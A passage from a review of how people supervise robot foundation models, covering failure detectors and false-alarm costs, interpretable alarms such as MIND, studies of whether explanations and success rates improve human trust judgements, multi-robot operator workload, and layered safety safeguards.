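If one person watches ten of these robots and each run takes a minute, the 1,000 runs take 100 minutes, with an alarm about every 71 seconds. At 30 seconds per check, the supervisor spends 42 minutes on alarms, 24 of them on false alarms. Some alarms will also overlap. The detector is still useful, because it cuts the number of runs to check from 1,000 to 84 and misses only four failures. But for 90% of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4%. If the robots become more reliable and the detector stays the same, a larger share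 of the alarms will be false.

Checking an alarm costs only attention, but stopping the robot also costs time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting after every alarm costs as much as never intervening:

$$f^{*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta+C_{\text{never}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate, $d$ is the share of failures the detector catches, $c$ is the cost of one step, $T_f-t_d$ is the number of steps saved by stopping a failing run early, and $\Delta+C_{\text{never}}$ is the extra cost of interrupting a run that would have succeeded and starting again. For OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Plus, even an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. In matched tests, none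 of the real detectors evaluated did better than never intervening.

This model includes time and resets but leaves out breakage and injury. Its result therefore applies better to an arm sorting plastic bowls than to one carrying hot soup, because a supervisor may reasonably accept many more false alarms when a failure could do serious damage.

### Does the alarm come early enough?

An alarm is most useful while someone can still rescue the run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of simulated runs at regular intervals, then restored each saved state several times to try different responses. The policy OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 of 481 altered tasks. By their cautious estimate, only 14 of these failed runs included a saved moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if left to continue. The number rose to 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery,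 in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and backed away before continuing. For the other 32 failures, neither response met that standard at any saved moment, so an earlier alarm would probably have helped only by allowing an earlier reset.

The SAFE researchers compared their alarms with the times when people judged that a run had failed or needed help. They report accurate detection early in the runs, possibly before the failure occurs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* uses a looser standard. It counts an alarm as early if it comes before the task's shortest successful run would have finished, even though the failure may already have happened by then.

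Some warnings that seem good may reflect only elapsed time. In many tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps will then flag mostly failures. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares such a timer, which uses no sensors, with FIPER, a detector that combines the unfamiliarity of the camera image with the spread of planned movements. The same procedure set the thresholds for both. The timer's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of five tasks. On one of those four, PushT, the timer scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712.

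To confirm the explanation, Li and colleagues ran GR00T N1.7 for 816 new episodes and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when all runs had the same length and 0.965 when successful runs stopped early.

FIPER still has some value beyond timing. The clock never significantly outperformed it on a measure that rewards earlier alarms. Li and colleagues also looked at only the runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit, which the clock cannot tell apart. On these runs, FIPER scored between 0.53 and 0.67 across the four tasks with enough runs to judge.

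In a further test of 1,248 runs, the researchers measured how much camera images improved a failure detector that already used elapsed time and the robot's state and actions. The AUROC rose by 0.0035, short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a practical target. They conclude that useful early warning "remains unestablished" in their tests. Developers who report a detector's accuracy should therefore also report how well elapsed time alone predicts failure on the same runs.

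### From an alarm to a diagnosis

Ahmed and colleagues built their detector, MIND, so that an alarm comes with an explanation. Its inputs are the sparse-autoencoder features whose names had passed their tests, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". For each named feature, MIND records five numbers at every step:

- whether the feature is active now;
- the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active (three numbers);
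- how often it switched on or off over the last 16 frames.

These running averages let the detector distinguish a brief flicker from a lasting state. Without them and the switching rate, MIND's AUROC for OpenVLA fell from 0.92 to 0.79 in the goals suite. With $\mathbf{z}_t$ for all the numbers together, the score is a weighted sum,

$$s_t=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t+w_0.$$

Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights to distinguish frames of successful runs from frames recorded after a failure began. The score must stay above a threshold for three frames in a row to trigger an alarm, and they set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful training runs cause a false alarm.

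They illustrate the method with a toy vector of six features, recorded while the arm is still coming down towards a black bowl:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The active features indicate that the arm is approaching, will continue down and is about to close its gripper. The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is inactive. It should have been active if the policy had the bowl's position wrong and represented the bowl as already between the fingers. This points to the other explanation, that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. An observer watching the arm could not tell which explanation was right.

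A single frame would not trigger an alarm, so MIND compares the whole record with the average successful frame, $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$, whose score is $\bar{s}$. Because the score is a weighted sum, the difference splits exactly into one term for each number:

$$s_t-\bar{s}=\sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j}-\bar{z}_j).$$

A concept's contribution is the sum of the terms for all features with its name. The next table shows the calculation with invented weights and only one running average per concept.

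| Concept | Now | Usual | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 | 0.60 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 | 0.30 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Arm going down next | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The score is 2.3 above normal, and the largest contributions come from the decision to close and the missing grasp. An absent concept can contribute to the score when its absence is unusual. A language model turns the list of concepts into a short note for the supervisor. Its prompt restricts it to concepts on the list and requires it to describe an inactive feature as something the policy did not represent, not as a fact about the bowl.

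The answer is clear in the toy vector because its values were chosen for the example. In a real run, an inactive "gripper near the bowl" feature is weaker evidence, because named features are often inactive even when their concepts are true. Ahmed and colleagues also have not steered this feature.

In a recorded run of the same task, the explanation was less clear. MIND raised the alarm at step 66, 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl became active. The note correctly described repeated decisions to close without a lasting grasp. But the largest contribution, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, and a supervisor can learn little about the cause from that.

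### How well MIND detects failures

For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a similar detector that used the raw activations, a difference within the margin of error. At the chosen thresholds, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, while the other detector caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. At the 4% failure rate in the earlier example, about 58% of MIND's alarms would be real, compared with 40% of the other detector's. However, the test included only 88 successful runs, so the false alarm rates represent about three runs for MIND and five for the other detector.

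The 0.991 also comes from a version of MIND that scores the named features with a decision tree. Only the version that uses a weighted sum can split its score exactly into each feature's contribution, and this result doesn't show that it detects failures equally well on $\pi_{0.5}$.

MIND detects failures better than it predicts them. Its median alarm on $\pi_{0.5}$ came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for raw activations. A rule that flagged unusually long runs took 158 steps, so MIND detects more than run length. Ahmed and colleagues also removed the advantage of run length on two other simulated tasks by using only the opening frames. MIND's AUROC was then 0.58 and 0.72, though most failures on the harder task happened after those frames.

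In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla also predicted $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures on LIBERO from simple internal signals. The confidence of probes for movement direction was the strongest signal, and probes for gripper state were weaker.

Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm in two tasks, placing a pot and lid on a stove and stacking cups. The main version scored 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, and both results were compatible with guessing. The best of several versions they had specified in advance scored 0.84 on the stove task. It caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. For the cups, the best version scored 0.70 and caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught every failure on the second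 cup but none on the first. Picking the best version after seeing the results makes its figures somewhat optimistic.

The researchers attribute the weak results to the operator stopping a failing arm after about two seconds. As a result, only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed runs showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. Any workplace that trains a detector on its own robots faces the same problem, because a careful operator will leave the detector few examples of failure to learn from.

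### Are the explanations correct?

Ahmed and colleagues checked the explanations in three ways. In one, they refitted the detector 20 times on resampled data to see whether the explanations were stable. The concept that had contributed most to an alarm stayed among the top three in a median of 90% to 95% of the refits.

They then asked the language model about the grasp, the hold, the placement and the motion, and compared its answers with MIND's record. The answers matched 85% to 89% of the time for OpenVLA and 75% of the time for $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation. The note therefore summarises the features fairly accurately, but even a perfect summary of them could name the wrong failure.

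The strictest check compared the failure type in the note with what happened. The table also shows a simple rule that picks the failure type from the same record without a language model.

| Test | Note correct | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial suite | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, objects suite | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, goals suite | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm, stove | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

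Overall, the note was right for 15 of OpenVLA's 48 failures and about a third of $\pi_{0.5}$'s in simulation. On the real stove task, the notes often did not distinguish a lid the hand had never grasped from one it had failed to place, because features for holding the lid became active briefly in both cases. On the cup task, the model identified the right failure in 4 of 10 cases, but it labeled at most two of the eight successful runs normal.

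Ahmed and colleagues trace the errors to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish some failures from others. The rule's similar score supports this, since a better writer could not supply information missing from the record. For now, a safety engineer can use the note to decide which part of a recording to examine first, but should not order a repair based on it.

### Alarms that propose a correction

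MIND does not tell the robot how to recover. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds a vision-language model that checks a VLA's planned movement whenever the gripper is about to open or close. The model is given the camera image and asked whether the movement will work. If its answer begins with "No", it also gives the direction and size of a shift or rotation, which software adds to the planned movement before the robot moves.

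Yang and colleagues trained this model on existing robot recordings, without manual labels. They found the moments when the gripper opened or closed, took frames from around each one, and calculated how far the gripper was in each frame from its position at the grasp. Software turned these differences into verbal corrections. The model therefore learned how to reach the position of a successful grasp, but not why a policy had missed it.

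Yang and colleagues report that the complete system outperformed other leading VLAs on LIBERO and another simulated benchmark, and they ran it on real robots. The system also smooths movements by combining earlier predictions, so these comparisons don't show how much the corrections contributed.

For the bowl, the check comes at the right moment, just before the gripper closes, and with a correct answer the robot would move its fingers to the rim without waiting for a person. But the correction depends on judging a small gap from an image, which the models in *FailBench* did poorly. The check also runs only when the gripper changes state, so it would not detect a pot slipping from a closed gripper on the way to the stove.

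## Do explanations help people judge when to trust a robot?

A reasoning chain, a failure note or a success rate helps a supervisor if it leads them to predict the robot's behaviour more accurately, rely on the robot in more of the right cases, or stop it at better moments. Reported trust doesn't show whether an explanation has helped, because an explanation can raise trust in a robot that is about to fail. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the robot. Besides questionnaires, they suggest measuring how often people correctly anticipate a robot's behaviour and how often they intervene.

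A fair test has to count decisions about good attempts and bad ones. Let $h$ be the share of good attempts that a supervisor allows to continue, and $m$ the share of bad attempts that they allow to continue. The difference

$$D=h-m$$

measures how well the supervisor tells them apart. An operator who allows 70% of good grasps and 50% of bad ones has a $D$ of 20 percentage points. If a fluent explanation raises these shares to 90% and 70%, the operator trusts the arm more but distinguishes good grasps from bad ones no better.

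### Success rates and failure descriptions

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test with embodied foundation models in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or kept failing checks. The other 101 saw real evaluation data from published tests of OpenVLA and two other multi-task policies, covering 16 tasks, most of them kitchen chores.

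For each task, participants saw the request, a picture of the robot before it moved, and up to four kinds of information. The examples here are for the request to move a green bottle of tea to the refrigerator door.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot estimates that it can do this 1 time in 5 |
| Estimated failure | It may try to pick up something other than the green tea |
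| Success rate on a related task | It has done a similar task 4 times in 5 |
| Failure on a related task | It grasped the can but then halted |

Each participant saw all 16 combinations of information, from none to all four kinds, paired at random with the 16 tasks. After rating the robot, they watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers drew the outcome at random according to the real success rate, so about 80% of viewers saw the robot succeed at a task with an 80% success rate.

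The "estimates" were test results that the researchers presented as the robot's own predictions. They were more accurate than a real robot's estimates are likely to be. OpenVLA's confidence, for example, separates successful runs from failed ones little better than chance. The experiment therefore shows how people use good estimates.

Participants felt better informed with each added kind of information, and most found all four useful. Their predictions improved much less.

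| Information | Found it useful | Significantly improved predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 79% | Yes |
| Estimated failure | 63% | No |
| Success rate on a related task | 84% | No |
| Failure on a related task | 71% | No |

With the estimated success rate, participants predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time. That is a poor result, because always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, the robots' average success rate. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from how far people agreed that they were confident in the robot's success. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and everything else, including a neutral answer, as a prediction of failure.

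When participants were most confident in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues see a possible mismatch between people's expectations and the robot's record. The size of the mismatch is unclear because participants answered "strongly agree" rather than giving a probability. But at that rate the robot fails about one time in four, and 76% is only ten points above the average for all the tasks, so even people's strongest confidence was only a weak guide to which tasks the robot did well.

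The success rates for related tasks may not have helped because they can differ greatly from the rate for the requested task. In the tea example, the robot succeeded at the similar task four times as often as at the requested one. Nineteen participants wrote that their use of such data depended on how similar the tasks were. Overall, 31 participants favoured real data and 30 favoured estimates.

Failure descriptions neither improved predictions nor made people more comfortable with the robot, but they may still be useful. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot that warns it may drop a vase. The warning does little to help a person predict whether the robot will drop the vase, but the person knows to stand close enough to catch it. Their experiment could not detect this benefit, because participants watched recordings and could not intervene.

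The team also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. The arm ran a policy trained for that one task rather than a foundation model. They also found all four kinds of information useful, and they worried more concretely about damage, such as a can falling on a tiled floor. The researchers asked participants what they wanted to know but did not test whether knowing it improved their predictions.

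### What people conclude from watching

Supervisors also judge a robot by watching it, and older experiments found that this can lead them to trust it too little or too much. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* that faulty navigation made people less willing to follow a robot's guidance, yet people in emergency-evacuation experiments sometimes followed unreliable robots under pressure. Robinette and colleagues ran a well-known study of this kind with 26 participants. These results are a reason to be cautious about explanations that researchers test only on calm people at a desk, because someone who reads a warning carefully there may ignore it in an emergency.

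In a more recent experiment, run online, Violette, Wu and colleagues (*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to 5.

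The table shows how the average score changed after one video. In the last column, the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without grasping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze on the way to the bottle | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
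| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded without a failure | | +1.31 |

Clumsy and stalled movements lowered people's trust in the robot the most, while a smooth movement with the wrong object lowered it only a little. 42% of the people who watched the robot put a thermos in the trash thought it had succeeded. The evidence that the kinds of failure differ in their effect on trust is weak, because the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance once they corrected for running several tests. A person controlled the arm in every video, although participants did not know this.

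If the pattern holds, people watching a VLA will miss some of its most common errors. In Kwon and colleagues' simulated tests, more than 70% of failing instructions led to a wrong target or plan. An explanation might help most with these failures. An operator can see a gripper push a bottle aside without an explanation, but might mistake a thermos for the bottle the robot was supposed to move. The text "picking up the thermos" could alert them to the error.

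People also forgave failures quickly. Violette and colleagues found no evidence that a success after a failure impressed viewers less than a success alone, and later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability. But one success is weak evidence that a robot is reliable, because even a robot that fails half the time will succeed after half of its failures.

People may mind freezing less when they judge how severe a failure is. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), participants considered planning and grasping failures about equally severe, and the researchers treated freezing as a low-severity failure. Violette and colleagues' participants, however, punished freezing heavily. Both results can be right, because an arm that freezes still loses the bet even though it breaks nothing.

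Naderi and colleagues measured people's trust in a four-legged robot with an arm while they worked with it. Thirty students built a small wall from foam bricks that the robot delivered and, in a separate task, sent it to count the remaining bricks. The researchers scripted the robot's successes and failures. After a success it showed a happy face and gave a short confirmation, and after a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average rating before using the robot was 65.3.

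| Moment | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and happy face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Failure lowered trust by about 20 points. After the apology, trust regained 44% of the loss in one task and 38% in the other. Some of that recovery might have happened without an apology, but no failure came without one, so the experiment offers no comparison. It also can't separate the effect of success from that of the happy face, because every success came with one.

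The apology gave participants no information about the fault or about whether the next attempt would go better. It mainly restored their view of the robot as friendly and communicative, while their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. Trust therefore recovered by eight or nine points without any new evidence that the robot was reliable. Naderi and colleagues also compared the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots with the five most positive. In the delivery task, the apology lowered trust further among the negative group. With five people in each group, this is very weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that people respond to the same robot in different ways.

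### Explanations that persuade

The most detailed evidence on fluent written explanations comes from a study without robots. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

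The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer. The last column of the table, $D$, is calculated from the other two.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $D$ (points) |
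|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" is stronger than their figures support. Full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it led them to accept many more of the right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted. The one-sided argument led them to accept more of both. Only giving arguments both for and against an answer clearly reduced how many wrong answers people accepted, and they still accepted nearly half of them.

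The differences are also small in absolute terms. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven answers.

Full reasoning and two-sided arguments gave almost the same $D$, but full reasoning would suit an arm that sorts plastic bowls, where needless interruptions are the main concern, while two-sided arguments would suit one that carries hot soup. With two-sided arguments, the operator might read that the front camera shows the fingers around the bowl but the side camera shows a gap.

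People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the model's actual reasoning helpful in only 56.5%. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found that reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). A developer who chose explanations by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the more persuasive ones, as one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

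Unlike these participants, robot supervisors can often check the result themselves. Among participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem, those who saw no explanation judged 80.0% of answers correctly, the highest rate of any group. An operator beside the arm who can see that the bowl is on the floor similarly knows the outcome without an explanation. Explanations probably matter more to a remote operator with a poor camera view, or to an engineer looking for a cause that a camera couldn't show.

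*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to robotics, though still without a real robot. Thirty people read plans for a robot with two grippers that had to move balls between rooms. Some plans came from a classical planning program, which was always right, and others came from GPT-4o, which was right half the time. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after they learned more about the plan.

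The correctness of the plans affected trust the most. Average trust in the classical planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 once participants learned that its plans were correct, while trust in GPT-4o stayed near 4. Explaining GPT-4o's plans did not significantly change trust in it. Explanations did help people decide which plans to accept, raising the average number of correct decisions from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2.

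That improvement is weak evidence that explanations written by the model itself would help, because the researchers wrote these by hand. Each one stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Participants read this before deciding, but they judged the unexplained plans before learning the result. The experiment therefore tested whether people act on a reliable verdict, and they still got about 12% of the decisions wrong.

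In another condition, participants could pick a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. They trusted it somewhat more afterwards than they trusted the basic version (4.45 against 3.85), but judged its plans slightly less accurately (1.38 against 1.52). Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may expect a revised plan to be correct. A supervisor who corrects a robot in words could likewise assume that the correction worked and stop watching it.

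### Showing mistakes and limits

People can also learn about a robot before it starts work. School pupils often remember a method better after they find the error in a wrong solution, and Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this approach to teach people how robots behave in small grid worlds. In one of these, a taxi robot delivering a package had to weigh crossing mud against taking a longer route. Thirty-nine people watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path in new layouts. One group only made predictions, another also explained its reasoning, and a third first explained what was wrong with an incorrect path.

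Thirty participants returned a day or so later for another test. The groups that had explained their reasoning or corrected wrong paths gave more correct answers than they had the first time, while the group that had simply answered gave fewer. With only 8 to 12 people per group, these differences were far from statistically significant. The wrong paths came from misunderstandings common among earlier learners, not from the robot's own mistakes. The experiment therefore only weakly supports teaching with errors, and only indirectly supports showing supervisors a robot's real failures.

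Other evidence makes it reasonable to show these videos. In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, 23 people asked for more information about how the robot fails and how often, and 8 wanted to watch it attempt the task repeatedly. The mix of videos would matter, because a single clip strongly affected people's bets in Violette and colleagues' experiment. If an arm succeeds nine times in ten, showing one success and one failure would make it look much worse than it is, and showing only successes would make it look better. A developer could choose clips at random from real runs, as Sheidlower and colleagues did.

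Displays of a robot's limits have had clearer effects. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) address the problem that people overestimate what a robot can see and ask it to handle objects outside its view. They tested four ways of marking the edges of that view in augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the user's surroundings, with 41 people doing a joint assembly task. Markings in the task space led to the most accurate judgements, although people took longer to interpret them. Making the robot's eye sockets look deeper also improved accuracy, and a manufacturer could build deeper sockets into the robot's head.

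*Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) covers more kinds of limit. Its augmented-reality display uses menus, colours and short explanations to show what the robot can do with each object and what prevents it from doing more. In a user study, participants formed accurate ideas of the robot's limits and worked with it to resolve problems. A vision-language model helps fill in the object properties and robot limits, so an error in its output could mislead the user about what the robot can do.

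These displays work best for limits that someone can specify. Software can calculate where a camera's view ends and draw that boundary. The limits of a VLA's competence are much harder to draw, because small differences in the starting layout can determine whether it succeeds, as Grant and colleagues' tests of $\pi_{0.5}$ showed.

### Explanations from VLAs, tested on supervisors

None of these experiments tested whether supervisors stopped a robot at better moments when given a VLA's reasoning chain or a diagnosis from its internal features. Sheidlower and colleagues used recordings of real policies, but their participants read performance data and could not intervene. Violette and colleagues used a human-operated arm, Naderi and colleagues scripted the failures, and Palod and colleagues used exam questions. Few participants in any of the studies supervised robots for a living.

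Researchers often test whether a robot's explanations are accurate before they test whether the explanations help people. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes an assistive robot that correctly explained every failure to locate an object, but only 78.79% of errors in its record of the scene's state. The paper proposes a user study to test whether people find the explanations helpful. Even accurate explanations may not help. The review *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites some work in which robots' explanations failed to improve users' understanding or decisions, and other work in which explanations at several levels of detail improved comprehension.

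A suitable experimental design already exists. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), remote operators with different levels of experience watched a simulated tracked robot explore a tunnel, and each could intervene once per mission. The researchers recorded the robot's movements in advance, so all operators saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The researchers logged the time of each intervention and where the operator sent the robot, then simulated the outcome.

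The same design could use recorded VLA runs, some of which end in failure. One group of operators would see no explanation, another the policy's own reasoning chain, and a third an equally fluent chain from a different run of the same task. If the borrowed chain helped as much as the real one, the benefit would not come from information about that run. The experiment would need to be larger than most of those described here. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of failures that operators stop would take roughly 360 failing runs per group, assuming independent decisions, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

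### One operator, several robots

Many supervisors will have little time to read explanations because they look after several robots. *HELP* (2026) describes two people supervising twelve robots that are learning new tasks. One sits wearing a virtual-reality headset and takes over robots remotely. The other walks the floor, resets the work area and uses a portable keyboard to make a robot hand over control when its behaviour looks wrong. Splitting the job is meant to reduce the remote operator's mental load, since learning to control an arm for precise work can take weeks or months.

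A simple calculation gives the average load on a shared operator. If each of $N$ robots runs for a time $T_{\text{auto}}$ and needs help for a time $T_{\text{int}}$, the operator is busy for a share

$$\rho_N=N\,\frac{T_{\text{int}}}{T_{\text{auto}}}$$

of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies this to measurements from a single robot and estimates that ten robots would keep one person busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The highest figure comes from handling test tubes, where a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work.

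Even at 30.8%, if the test-tube robots needed help at random moments, about a quarter of their requests would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot. The estimate also covers only real interventions, not the time the operator would spend checking a failure detector's false alarms.

In a simulation reported in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with no experience of remote control guided automated cars through road works, with one to four cars requesting help at the same time. Participants had two minutes to deal with them all. Each car started at about 120 kilometres an hour with 200 metres of path already planned, enough for six seconds at that speed. If nobody extended the path before the car reached its end, the car had to wait, and traffic could build up behind it.

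| Cars asking at once | Workload (20-point scale) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 8.85 |
| 4 | 9.54 |

Missed requests and cars' waiting time also rose with the number of cars. Pilot tests had shown that handling four cars at once was highly demanding, so the researchers did not test more than four. The simulation had no communication delay, and its participants were young and interested in automated cars, so real operations could be harder. Trained operators would probably do better than novices, though.

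The way operators gave instructions also affected their workload. Depending on the condition, they drew the path with the mouse, placed points along it, or chose one of up to three paths that the system proposed. Choosing a path led to the lowest average workload, at 6.06, compared with 7.95 for placing points and 9.74 for drawing. It also led to the fewest delays, and participants preferred it.

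For a busy operator, a few drawn paths may be a better explanation than a paragraph of reasoning, because they show what the car will do and prompt a decision at the same time. But Colley and colleagues did not measure whether operators would notice a bad proposal. An operator with four cars waiting may pick the first path that looks plausible.

Operators also want information that a proposed path doesn't show. Colley and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 15 people monitoring ten automated trucks complained that they could not see all around a truck and did not know when it would be able to drive itself again.

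Alerts can reach people who are looking elsewhere. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched automated ground vehicles and aircraft for rare hazards. They rated their own awareness of the situation higher with alerts they could feel, with or without a visual signal, than with visual alerts alone, and their workload did not increase. Monitoring aircraft was harder than monitoring ground vehicles. The ratings show that people felt better informed, but they may not respond faster or more accurately.

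Driverless-car companies already work at a much larger scale. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If all the cars were driving and each agent helped one at a time, the agents could keep up only if the average car needed help less than 2.3% of the time.

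Outsiders can't calculate the actual load because they don't know how often the cars request help. Seven companies refused to give that figure to US Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Those that disclosed an average communication delay reported one-way averages of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Agents at most of these companies advise the car rather than steer it, so the time they take to understand a scene probably matters more than the delay.

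The companies also told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But US accident investigators had found that, in one case, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended.

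## What evidence do developers offer before deployment?

People can trust a machine without explanations of its individual decisions if it has a good record and something limits the harm when it fails. An estimated success rate also improved people's predictions in Sheidlower and colleagues' study. Developers can therefore offer test results and safeguards instead of explanations. Google DeepMind has published both for its Gemini Robotics models, along with limits on how customers may use them.

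### Layers of protection

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard has gaps, but a hazard must get through every safeguard to cause an accident.

Semantic safeguards depend on the model recognising danger. In one example, a model given a video of a child near an electrical outlet identified the risk of a shock and estimated the last moment someone could intervene. Physical safeguards limit the movement itself. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the first model in the series, VLAs need a connection to safety-critical low-level controllers, depending on the robot and its surroundings. Operational safeguards concern how people install and supervise the robot. The company has not tested its models on every make of robot, and it makes customers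 responsible for using them safely.

The layers protect people best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, a hazard gets past all three with probability $0.1^3$, or one time in 1,000. Now suppose 1% of hazards are invisible to every layer, perhaps because the model, the controller and the remote operator all rely on the same camera. If each layer still misses 10% overall, about 1.1% of hazards get past all three, roughly eleven times as many. A developer's list of three layers is therefore little evidence about the risk unless someone has checked for causes that could defeat all of them.

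A safeguard that stops the robot when a person comes close could belong to either the semantic or the physical layer. Google DeepMind says on its safety page for Gemini Robotics 1.5 that its models can detect people entering the work area and should then stop, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers call a function safety-rated when they have shown that it fails rarely enough for people to depend on it.

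The company has since improved the function. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that plans tasks and commands a VLA, is better at detecting people and stopping the robot safely. Hansen and Xu (2026) add in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and let it resume work only once the area was clear. Neither announcement describes the stop as safety-rated.

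### What the safety benchmarks measure

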